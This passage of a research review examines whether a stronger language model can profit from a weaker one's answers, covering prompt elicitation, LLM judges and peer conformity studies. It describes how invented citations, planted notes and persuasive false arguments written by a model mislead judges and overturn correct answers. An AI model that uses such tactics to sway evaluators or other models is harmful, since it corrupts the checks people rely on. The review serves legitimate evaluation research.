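Hakim then gave these 115 problems to three small and four large models with different prompts. With the ordinary prompt, the small models scored 84.4% and the large ones 40.2%. When the prompt asked for a brief answer, the large models rose 26.3 points to 66.5% and the small ones fell 3.1 points, so the small models' lead shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8. The table shows a lead for the small models as a positive gap.

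| Benchmark | Problems tested | Inverse-scaling problems | Gap, ordinary prompt | Gap, brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 285 | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 300 | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 300 | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 300 | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
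| All | 1,485 | 115 | 44.2 | 14.8 |

The large models overtook the small ones on GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, and Hakim concludes that the large models had abilities that didn't show under the ordinary prompt. But the reversals depend on few answers. Four large models gave 52 answers to the 13 GSM8K problems, so their 7.7-point lead amounts to about four answers. On MMLU-STEM, the lead amounts to about seven answers out of 44.

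More seriously, the brief prompt changed more than the length of the answers. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the ordinary prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer". The brief prompt said that the question was multiple choice and asked for the letter of the answer plus one sentence of explanation. The marking program looked for a letter and counted the answer as wrong if it couldn't find one. A large model that correctly explained the answer in words could therefore get no credit until the brief prompt asked it for a letter. If the program found no explicit statement of the answer, it took the first isolated letter from A to D in the last sentence, so it might also count the article "A" at the start of that sentence as option A.

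BoolQ offers a partial check because its ordinary prompt already limited answers to "Yes" or "No". The brief prompt allowed more, asking for up to ten words including a reason, and the gap did not shrink. Hakim attributes this to the more elaborate reasoning that questions about a passage need. We would also expect this result if much of the improvement elsewhere came from telling models how to present their answers.

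His own error analysis fits poorly with the idea that long answers are the main problem. He read 100 wrong answers from large models and classed 82% of those on BoolQ as long, faulty reasoning, compared with 43% on ARC-Easy. Yet shorter answers narrowed the gap by more than 50 points on ARC-Easy and not at all on BoolQ.

A third prompt instructed models to give only the answer. Both this prompt and the brief one required a letter on the multiple-choice questions, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of length. The large models wrote less with the answer-only prompt than with the brief one, but their accuracy fell from 66.5% to 61.7%. Hakim takes this to mean that some reasoning helps. It also means that the study's cleanest comparison of length doesn't show an advantage for shorter answers.

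Hakim read 200 randomly chosen responses and found that the marking program had extracted 98.5% of the answers correctly. That is reassuring about the benchmarks as a whole but less so about the 115 problems, which he chose because the program had marked so many of the large models' answers wrong. An error rate of 1.5% across all 46,035 responses would mean about 690 errors, and they would tend to be concentrated in these problems.

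The length limit is probably less important. The program stopped every response at 512 tokens, which could cut off a long solution before the answer. But the large models' median response to the ordinary prompt was 197 tokens, which suggests that few reached the limit. The limit may still have affected some of the longer GSM8K solutions.

The choice of problems creates another bias, as it may have done in the step-by-step rerun by Saxena and colleagues. Hakim picked problems on which large models had done badly with one prompt, so the models' scores would probably have risen even if the brief prompt were no better in general. Testing the brief prompt on the other 1,370 problems would have shown how many correct answers it makes wrong. The gain of 26.3 points is about 30 more correct answers per large model, so it would be cancelled if the brief prompt made correct answers wrong on 2.2% of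 the other problems.

The choice of models also makes the result hard to generalise. Two of the four "large" models in the experiment, with 32 billion and 67 billion parameters, fall below Hakim's own threshold of 70 billion. He says he chose large models partly because they showed the problem strongly, so he calls the 67% reduction in the gap an upper bound. All four are older models, and none is a leading reasoning model of 2026.

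The basic comparison also has inconsistencies. The appendix refers to 10 small models and 11 large ones, but its list of all 31 contains 19 with at most 10 billion parameters and only four with at least 70 billion. If Hakim used those four, one failure would lower the large models' accuracy on a problem to 75%, and the problem would count as inverse scaling if 16 of the 19 small models got it right. The main text and the appendix also name different models for the brevity experiment.

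The study is therefore decent evidence that changing the prompt can correct many of the large models' wrong answers, but much weaker evidence that brevity is the reason. A prompt that asked for a letter but allowed an explanation of any length would help to separate the effect of brevity from the effect of asking for a letter. The 7.7% figure is also uncertain because it depends on which models Hakim compared and how the program marked their answers.

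### Telling missing ability from poor elicitation

A stronger model may get a question wrong because it lacks the knowledge or skill, or because the prompt and settings fail to bring out an ability it has. The best evidence for the second explanation is that changing the prompt restores the right answer. For example, Claude Opus 4 could count two games, because it did so when it didn't reason at length. If the model answered correctly but the marking program missed the answer, neither explanation applies, and the evaluator should fix the program.

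When Saxena and colleagues reran yes/no questions with step-by-step reasoning, a model could have changed a wrong answer to the right one by guessing, so those corrections are not convincing. Numerical answers are better evidence, since a model is unlikely to guess the solution to a GSM8K problem. Repeating the test with several wordings would also help show whether the improvement depends on one particular prompt.

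The new prompt must not supply the missing knowledge either. When Gema and colleagues showed models other students' habits and grades, the models could learn how study and grades were related, so their better predictions don't prove that they already knew. A prompt that only asks for less reasoning adds no such information, so an improvement is easier to attribute to elicitation.

When a new prompt doesn't help, another one still might, so the cause remains uncertain. Testing the skills that a question requires can narrow it down. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) did this with software diagrams whose arrows run the opposite way from what a model would expect. In the InternVL3.5 family, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 39.1%, while the 4-, 8- and 38-billion-parameter models scored 1.7%, 15.0% and 18.8%. Larger models seemed to be misled more by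 their expectations.

Two separate tests of the necessary skills changed the interpretation of these scores. The 4-billion and 8-billion versions couldn't read arrows reliably even when nothing in the diagram was misleading, so their low scores are weak evidence about the effect of expectations. Only the 38-billion version in the family passed both tests, and misleading expectations remain a plausible explanation for its errors. The 2-billion version scored best but did not pass both tests, so its lead is poor evidence that it understood the diagrams better.

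Elicitation has a firmer limit with factual knowledge. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 reasoning models factual questions to answer without looking anything up. More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy and often produced more false statements. Much of the increase came from models attempting questions they had declined to answer when they reasoned less. In some cases, a model reached a wrong conclusion early and then fabricated details to support it.

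Zhao and colleagues explain that a model that reasons for longer without consulting any source can use only the question and what it learned in training. Reasoning may help it recall a fact it has learned, but cannot add information about one it hasn't. A better prompt won't correct an error caused by a missing fact, but another model's answer might, because even a model that is weaker on average may have learned that fact.

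## Whether the stronger model can pick out the better answer

A weaker model's answer helps only if the stronger model can tell that the answer is better than its own. Models acting as judges recognize the better answer fairly well on questions they can answer themselves, but much less well on questions they get wrong, which are the only ones where a weaker model could correct them.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

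Someone factoring 8,633 by hand has to try one prime after another until they reach 89, but they can check the answer 89 × 97 with one multiplication.

Checking an answer isn't always easier than finding it. Suppose someone claims that 8,641 is prime. The claim is true, but it gives the checker no factors to multiply, so the checker has to repeat the whole search for them.

The better answer is easiest to pick out when an outside test can check the answers. A computer can run a repaired program against a set of tests, and a proof checker can check each line of a proof written in a formal language. The stronger model then only has to accept the result, as the simulated coding cascade did when it kept every fix that passed the benchmark's tests. But a program may pass every test and still fail on an untested input, and a proof checker can't verify that the formal statement means the same as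 the original question.

Without such a test, the model may still be able to follow the argument step by step. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, give an example from information theory. A channel adds noise with a power of 1 to a signal, and the power of the output can be at most 2. The question asks for the channel's capacity in bits, which is

½ log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power).

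One answer uses a signal power of 2 and gets 0.79 bits. The other accounts for the noise included in the output, so it uses a signal power of 1 and gets the correct capacity of 0.5 bits. A model that made the mistake in the first answer may detect it when reading the second, because the answers differ in only one step.

Choosing is hardest when the stronger model sees only the final answers. Given just "0.79" and "0.5", it has no steps to check and must solve the problem again. If it repeats its mistake, it will pick the wrong answer and treat the match with its new solution as confirmation.

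Tan and colleagues also tested whether judging is easier than solving. They took hard questions with known answers and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept only the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once, and made 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. A judge saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and got no credit if it contradicted itself. The researchers then asked four models to solve the same questions from scratch.

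| Model | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging | All: solving | All: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% | 40.3% | 47.1% |

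(The paper gives Llama's score for solving mathematics as 63.27%, which is impossible on 56 questions. It appears to have swapped this score with the one for reasoning, so the table uses the other figure.)

Across all the questions, judging was about as hard as solving. Every model judged better than it solved in mathematics, though for Llama the difference was only one question, and the reverse was true for every model in coding. Tan and colleagues suggest that errors are easier to spot in mathematics than in programs. The judges read the programs without running them, so they couldn't use the tests that would have made coding the easiest case. Both categories are small (56 mathematics questions and 42 coding questions), and all four models are now old.

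### When choosing beats answering alone

The score formula from the running example extends to any two models. Let *B* be the share of questions that both models get right, *W* the share of weaker-only wins and *S* the share of stronger-only wins. If the stronger model always acts on its pick, it keeps all of *B*, gains a fraction *r* of *W* and holds on to a fraction 1 − *f* of *S*, so

accuracy = *B* + *rW* + (1 − *f*)*S*.

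The stronger model alone scores *B* + *S*. Choosing between the two answers scores higher when *rW* is larger than *fS*, which means *r* must be more than *S*/*W* times *f*.

In the running example, *B* is 70, *W* is 5 and *S* is 15, so the stronger model improves on its original score of 85 only if its recognition rate *r* is more than three times its wrong-switch rate *f*. With a recognition rate of 60%, its score stays at 85 if the wrong-switch rate is 20%. The score rises to 70 + 3 + 13.5 = 86.5 if the wrong-switch rate is 10%, and falls to 84.25 if it is 25%.

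The judge raises the score only if it picks correctly on more than 75% of the 20 questions where exactly one model is right, because the stronger model would get 15 of them right by always keeping its own answer. A judge that picks correctly on 70% of them does much better than a coin toss but lowers the score from 85 to 84.

The minimum accuracy a chooser needs is higher when the weaker model is much weaker. In the image-classifier study described earlier, the smallest model alone was right on about 3.2% of images and the largest alone on about 36.8%. A chooser would have to be right on more than 92% of these images to beat the largest model. On the Qwen jigsaws, where the large model did worse despite its higher overall scores, choosing between the two models' answers at random would raise the expected score from the large model's 93 of 150 to about 110.

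If a stronger model scores 85 alone and 86.5 when it can choose between its own answers and the weaker model's, its first answers are not the best it can give. To find out whether the weaker model was necessary for that gain, an evaluator should also let the stronger model choose between two answers of its own, just as it should get a second attempt in the coding cascade.

When the two models give different wrong answers, the disagreement may prompt the stronger model to find the right one, a benefit the formula leaves out.

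### Judging questions the judge cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested judge models separately on questions they had answered correctly themselves and questions they had got wrong. Financial professionals wrote 160 of the questions, with full solutions. Each pair of questions took about an hour or more to create and verify. The test set also included 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three experts marked each of the 1,200 answers.

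Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each one saw a right and a wrong answer and had to pick the right one. It did this with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with an expert's answer as the reference.

The researchers measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

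A kappa of 0 means the judge does no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. When chance agreement is 50%, a judge that picks correctly 80% of the time has a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
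| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

GPT-4o's kappa without a reference was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on those it had got wrong. The questions it got wrong were presumably harder, which could explain some of the drop. But when GPT-4o was given an expert's answer, its kappa on those same questions rose to 0.83, so the two answers were not hard to tell apart for a judge that had the solution.

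Using its own answer as the reference helped every judge, but only when that answer was right. In the early GPT-4 experiment, writing a solution first greatly reduced grading errors, but GPT-4 could solve at least some of those problems by itself. On a weaker-only win, the stronger model's own solution is wrong, so comparing the answers with it may make its grading worse.

A good reference answer can matter more than a strong judge model. Krumdick and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could judge better with an expert's answer than GPT-4o could without one, even though Qwen got 46% of the finance questions right and GPT-4o got 68%.

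A wrong reference can be worse than none. MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4, and 15 of the 40 that the researchers checked had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. To see how much such errors matter, they varied the reference they gave the judges on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The average kappa was 0.69 with an expert's answer, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that experts had confirmed, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. So a reference written by a model also helped, provided it was correct. Judges occasionally noticed that a reference was wrong and overruled it.

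### How newer judges score

The five judges in that study date from 2024, and newer models score far higher on JudgeBench. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4o scored 56.6% and the best judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, scored 80.9%. Tan and colleagues compare these scores with 50% for random guessing. A judge that made a new guess each time it saw a pair would be right twice in a row on only 25% of pairs, so GPT-4o beat chance by more than the comparison suggests.

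*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right answer in 96.4% of JudgeBench pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 95.6% and GPT-5.4 in 81.2%. The test showed each pair of answers in only one order and left out ties, which made it easier. Under the same rules, GPT-4o scored 66.7%, about ten points more than in the original JudgeBench paper. Even allowing for this, the best judges have clearly improved.

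Newer models' high scores on JudgeBench don't show that they can judge answers to questions they can't answer themselves. GPT-4o sometimes failed the JudgeBench questions in 2024, but a leading model of 2026 can probably solve most of them and compare each answer with its own solution. A harder version would use questions that the new judges get wrong. When Tan and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the pairs of answers instead of GPT-4o, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%.

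A model that is strong in general isn't necessarily a strong judge, either. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-oss 120B (85.4%), an older open model from the same company that costs about a seventeenth as much to run on the same input. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, where they record correctness. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) found that small reasoning models such as Qwen3-8B could judge programs better than models of up to 70 billion parameters that did not reason first. All 26 judges in that study were unstable, and renaming variables, adding misleading comments or swapping the order of the answers could change their verdicts.

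### What a judge needs to see

A judge can't detect that an answer contradicts a document it hasn't seen. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then replied that they did not give enough information to determine the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in any of three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

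A test on a larger set of claims measured the effect using balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often the judge flags faulty claims and how often it leaves correct ones alone. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Even the worst judge with the source did far better than the best judge without it. When given only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% of the errors it had found with the full text.

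A reference answer cannot replace the source when a question has many acceptable answers. On news summaries, a judge that saw a correct reference summary but not the article scored 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 it scored with neither. Seeing the article improved the judge's precision, which is the share of its complaints that point to a real error, but adding the reference undid most of that improvement. On questions with a single answer, a reference helped, as Krumdick and colleagues also found. The measured effects are more reliable than the theory Kumar and colleagues use to explain them, because only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set in advance.

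Even a correct answer can mislead a judge that treats it as the only acceptable one. *AgentJudgeBench* tests judges on tool calling, where a model completes a task by calling software functions. Showing the judge the ground truth lowered agreement by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper suggests that both judges relied too heavily on the ground truth.

### Preference for the judge's own answer

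When the stronger model compares its own answer with a weaker model's, it may favour its own because that answer is better. In the running example, it would be right to do so on 15 of the 20 questions that only one model answers correctly. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer therefore doesn't measure bias.

One way to remove deserved preference is to subtract an independent estimate of quality from the score a judge gives its own answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) does this, and calls the estimates gold judgments. If a judge gives itself 8 out of 10 and the gold judgment is also 8, the measured bias is zero, even if every other model gets a 5.

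*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) took a similar approach with medical answers, comparing the rank each judge gave its own answer with the rank other judges gave the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the others did. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, so the pattern can't be explained simply by leading models correctly ranking their own answers highly. However, the other judges' rankings aren't ground truth, and some of the disagreements may be due to their mistakes.

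*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with objectively right and wrong answers. It measured how often a judge preferred its own answer when that answer was wrong and another model's was right. If the other model is the weaker one and the judge must pick one answer, this rate is 1 − *r*. Capable models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right. But when they were wrong, the more accurate models were more likely to prefer their own answers, especially among larger models. Letting the judges reason at length before deciding made them less likely to prefer their own wrong answers.

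A more capable model can prefer its own wrong answers at a higher rate and still make fewer wrong choices, because it makes fewer errors. Suppose one model gets 40 questions wrong that another model gets right, and prefers its own answer on half of them, making 20 wrong choices. A better model might get only 15 such questions wrong and prefer its own answer on 70% of them. It would make 10 or 11 wrong choices, although it is harder to correct when it is wrong.

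The rate may also rise because the questions models still get wrong as they improve tend to be harder, and a judge may pick a wrong answer to a hard question whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a test to separate this effect from self-preference. The test replaces the judge's own wrong answer with one from a similarly capable model and measures how often the judge picks it. If a judge picked its own wrong answers 40% of the time and the other model's 35% of the time, only 5 percentage points would be due to self-preference. Using a different judge could avoid those errors, but a judge of similar ability might well make the remaining ones too.

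Hiding who wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias in the medical study, which suggests that judges favour something in the text rather than the author's name. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, found a similarly small effect when Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed earlier verdicts. Telling it that a verdict was its own, rather than another model's, changed its accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. A likely explanation is that a model finds an argument convincing for the same reasons that led it to produce it.

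There is less evidence that judges favour other models from the same company. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked its successor Opus 4.7 fifth, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked it second and GPT-5.4 ranked it third. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) also reports no leniency within a company, on the grounds that each judge agreed least with human experts on models from its own provider. That evidence is weaker, since a judge that was too lenient towards those models would also disagree with the experts. Neither result rules out that judges prefer their own answers.

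### Persuasive wording and answers of similar quality

A judge may also pick the wrong answer because it is better presented. Yin and colleagues gave models pairs of answers to factual questions and added invented citations and academic jargon to the wrong one. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer in 78.8% of 500 pairs, and in 90.6% when warned about this kind of bias. The warning corrected 62 of its 106 errors and, judging from the totals, introduced about three new ones. This suggests that the citations had caused many of the original errors.

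Asking Opus to criticise its own verdict worked less well, correcting only 28 errors. In typical failures, Opus identified the citation as invented and the claim as false but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased. Other kinds of presentation hardly affected its accuracy. Opus chose the right answer in 99.0% of pairs when the wrong answer was worded confidently and the right one hesitantly, and in 97.6% when only the wrong answer had professional formatting.

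Judges also become less consistent when two answers are close in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question. The judge sees every pair in both orders, and the researchers count how often its two verdicts conflict.

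In the easy version, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on the hard version. Even the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave conflicting verdicts in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. People's verdicts also conflicted on about a third of pairs in complex tasks.

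Inconsistency limits how accurate a judge can be. If a judge reverses its choice on a quarter of pairs when the order of the answers changes, it is right only half the time on those pairs. Even if it is right on every other pair, its accuracy across both orders can't exceed 87.5% (75% + 12.5%). This limit assumes that each pair has one better answer, which may not be true of every pair in SAGE.

The SAGE result applies only partly to weaker-only wins, where one answer is right and the other is wrong. Those two answers are far apart in correctness even if they read alike. Feng and colleagues used another model's scores to confirm that answers in the hard version were closer in quality, but those scores measure overall quality rather than correctness alone.

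Consistency also doesn't prove that a judge is right, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order is even less informative. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B nearly always repeated its verdicts, but its choices split roughly 69% to 31% between the two positions when they should have split evenly.

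Writing down criteria before judging reduced conflicting verdicts by 16.1% in SAGE, and using a panel of judges improved results by up to 15%. More reasoning helped only slightly.

### Estimating the recognition and wrong-switch rates

None of these studies measures both rates for a stronger and a weaker current model. The study of harmful self-preference comes closest to measuring *r*. Measuring both rates would require recording each model's answer in advance, showing the stronger model the two answers in both orders, and counting the cases where only the weaker model was right separately from those where only the stronger model was right.

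The results from *No Free Labels* allow a rough estimate for GPT-4o. If the judge never declares a tie, a kappa of 0.30 means that it picks the right answer about 65% of the time, and a kappa of 0.78 means about 89%. Treating these as *r* = 65% and *f* = 11%, the stronger model in the running example would score

70 + 5 × 0.65 + 15 × 0.89 = 86.6.

When GPT-4o has its own answer as the reference, its kappas of 0.16 and 0.86 correspond to *r* = 58% and *f* = 7%, and the score would be about 86.9. The model recognises fewer of the weaker model's correct answers, but it also abandons fewer of its own, which are three times as common.

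These figures probably overstate *r*, because the wrong answer in a pair could come from any of the six models, not just GPT-4o, and some of GPT-4o's verdicts were ties. But choosing would still help in this example if *r* were much lower. With *f* at 11%, *r* only has to exceed 33%.

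## Whether the stronger model changes its answer when a weaker one disagrees

Most of the judges in the previous section compared two finished answers without knowing who wrote them. A model in a discussion, by contrast, has already given its own answer, which usually stays in the conversation. It may see who disagrees with it and how many do, and it can reply with an answer that nobody has proposed. It may also change its answer just because it is asked again.

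Many experiments on this use scripted peers. The researchers write lines such as "I go with (B)" and present them to the model as other participants' answers. This lets the researchers control how many peers there are and whether the peers are right. But scripted peers have no ability of their own, so these experiments can't show whether a model takes into account that a peer that disagrees with it is weaker.

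### Six peers and a second answer

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave four small open models 2,500 multiple-choice questions on logic, facts and common sense. Each model answered alone, then read one-line answers from six simulated peers and answered again. In some runs all six peers gave the right answer, and in others all six gave the same wrong answer, picked at random. In the baseline runs, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

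| Model | Right answers abandoned, mixed peers | Right answers abandoned, all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected, mixed peers | Wrong answers corrected, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

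When all the peers agreed on a wrong answer, the share of right answers that the models abandoned rose by 47.3 percentage points, but when all the peers were correct, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose by only 18.8 points. Qu and colleagues conclude that peers mislead these models much more easily than they correct them. If a stronger model responded to a weaker one in this way, its score in the running example would fall from 85 to about 78.

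The choice of baseline exaggerates the contrast. In the mixed runs, the right answer already had three votes, so unanimous correct peers added only three more, whereas any one wrong answer had at most one vote, so unanimous wrong peers added at least five. Comparing the two unanimous conditions gives a smaller gap, 62.9% against 51.5%. The questions also differ, because a model can only correct answers it got wrong, and the questions it got wrong are probably harder.

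The models behind this average also differed widely. Qwen followed the group almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, and Gemma hardly changed its answers. Mistral gave up half of its right answers even when three of the six peers supported them. When all six peers said they were unsure, Mistral and Llama still changed about 44% of their answers, so many of their changes had little to do with the peers' answers.

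The experiment is weak evidence about leading models, since these four have only 7 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2024. The peers also gave no reasons, so a model that had gotten a question wrong was told only that others disagreed, not where its mistake was.

### Changes that happen without any peers

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model changes its answer without seeing other models' answers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and disagreed on 1,048 of them. The researchers then had each copy answer nearly all of the disputed questions again under three conditions. The copies changed 37.0% of their answers when they were only told to reconsider, 46.9% when they saw the other four copies' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning behind those answers.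 A study without the first condition would have attributed to the other copies many changes that GPT-4o might have made anyway.

In this study, GPT-4o switched more readily to right answers than to wrong ones. When at least one peer had the right answer, GPT-4o switched to it from a wrong one 33.1% of the time. It switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one 24.4% of the time. These rates are adjusted for how many peers supported GPT-4o's first answer. Qu and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because GPT-4o is more capable than their four models, or because its peers gave real answers and often disagreed with each other.

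Seeing the peers' reasoning raised both rates by 7 to 8 points, so GPT-4o changed its answer more often but not more selectively. A majority vote of the five copies was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions whether they exchanged reasoning or each reconsidered alone, although the exchange used 57% more tokens.

Copies of the same model are also limited in how often they can correct each other. In 49% of the cases where GPT-4o reconsidered alone and kept a wrong answer, none of the other copies had the right answer either. A different model, even a weaker one, might have supplied it.

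### Resistance and receptivity

A developer who doesn't want a strong model to give in to wrong peers can tell it to stand firm. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested what this costs. They gave 23 open models, with 14 billion to 70 billion parameters, questions from MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions), and measured two rates:

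- Resistance is the share of right answers a model keeps when its peers all give the same wrong one.
- Receptivity is the share of wrong answers a model replaces with the right one when its peers all give it.

If the peers stand in for a weaker model, resistance corresponds to 1 − *f* and receptivity to *r*.

The researchers tested five prompting methods that asked for an immediate answer. Every method that clearly increased resistance also reduced receptivity. The strongest published method, Reflection, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. The researchers wrote one of the five themselves to avoid this problem, telling the model to judge the answers on their merits and change its own only for a reason it could name. That method still raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

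The average results for the five methods and the unmodified models fall close to a downward-sloping line when plotted against each other, with an R² between 0.80 and 0.90. Six points are few for fitting a line, but the slope was also negative within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other two tests. Hussain and Nielbo explain that a model with no other evidence can't tell a right peer from a wrong one, so an instruction to trust its own answer applies to both.

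The trade can still be worthwhile for a stronger model, because it has more right answers to keep. In the running example, a change as large as the one Reflection produced would save about 1.2 of the 15 questions that only the stronger model gets right, and lose about 0.8 of the 5 that only the weaker model gets right.

Step-by-step reasoning was the only method that sometimes improved both resistance and receptivity. In the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In the 37 subjects that depend on recall, it changed neither by a clear amount. On GPQA, it raised resistance by 4.7 points but lowered receptivity by 10.0. The researchers divided the MMLU subjects after seeing the overall pattern, which weakens the result, although an independent rater using their written rule agreed on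 56 of the 57. In the study by Qu and colleagues, which used smaller models, step-by-step reasoning reduced how often models abandoned right answers when their peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also reduced corrections from 52.7% to 32.5%.

Larger models were no better at resisting their peers' wrong answers. The share of right MMLU answers that a model gave up for the peers' wrong answer ranged from 1.8% to 83.7%, and was almost uncorrelated with the number of parameters the model uses at each step (correlation coefficient *r* = 0.01). Models that scored higher on MMLU tended to give up a smaller share of their right answers (*r* = −0.64), but also to accept fewer corrections (*r* = −0.42).

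Models also abandoned right answers more often when more peers disagreed. A single wrong peer overturned 11.2% of right answers on MMLU, 36.5% on GPQA and 42.5% on SimpleQA, while four unanimous wrong peers overturned 22.8%, 54.8% and 71.0%. The single-peer test is closest to one weaker model disagreeing with a stronger one. But Hussain and Nielbo didn't test one correct peer on its own, so these figures show only how often a model abandons a right answer.

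### Reasons, labels and position

A weaker model usually explains its answer, and a wrong explanation can be persuasive. Hao and colleagues tested this with one peer that always gave a wrong answer. Most of their 500 cases came from questions on which GPT-4o had already seemed easy to mislead, so the rates at which models were misled are higher than in ordinary discussions.

| What the peer provided | GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
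|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer with general text that doesn't address the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer with a plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

A plausible wrong argument persuaded all three models the most. Empty text also made GPT-4o give in more often, but it made DeepSeek give in less often. In about half of the cases, the prompt attributed a right answer to GPT-4o that it hadn't originally given, so those cases don't show the model abandoning its own conclusion.

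Reasons had a much smaller effect on the models Hussain and Nielbo tested. The models changed 22.8% of their MMLU answers when four wrong peers gave no reason, and 24.9% when the peers gave a one-line reason. The share fell to 18.6% when the peers instead claimed to be certain.

In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) found that a claim's position in the prompt also matters. Ni tested Qwen3.5-27B on 300 questions it had answered correctly in all seven preliminary tests. Without a note, the model got about 1% of them wrong. A note naming a wrong answer raised the error rate to 10.9% when it came before the question, in the system message (the developer's instructions), and to 21.7% when it came after the answer options. Adding a false argument reversed the pattern, with an error rate of 67.2% when the note came just before the question and 40.4% when it came after the options.

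Claude Opus 5.5 wrote these arguments to be as persuasive as possible, so a weaker model's sincere mistakes would probably do less damage. Confidently worded notes were also more effective than hedged ones ("probably B, but I am not sure"), by 16 points without an argument and 27 with one. This is compatible with Hussain and Nielbo's result, since they compared emphatic certainty with a plain statement rather than with an expression of doubt.

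Ni tested only one model, and others may behave very differently. He cites a 2026 study by Kumar and Chopra in which a note marked as coming from a verified source overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but fewer than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

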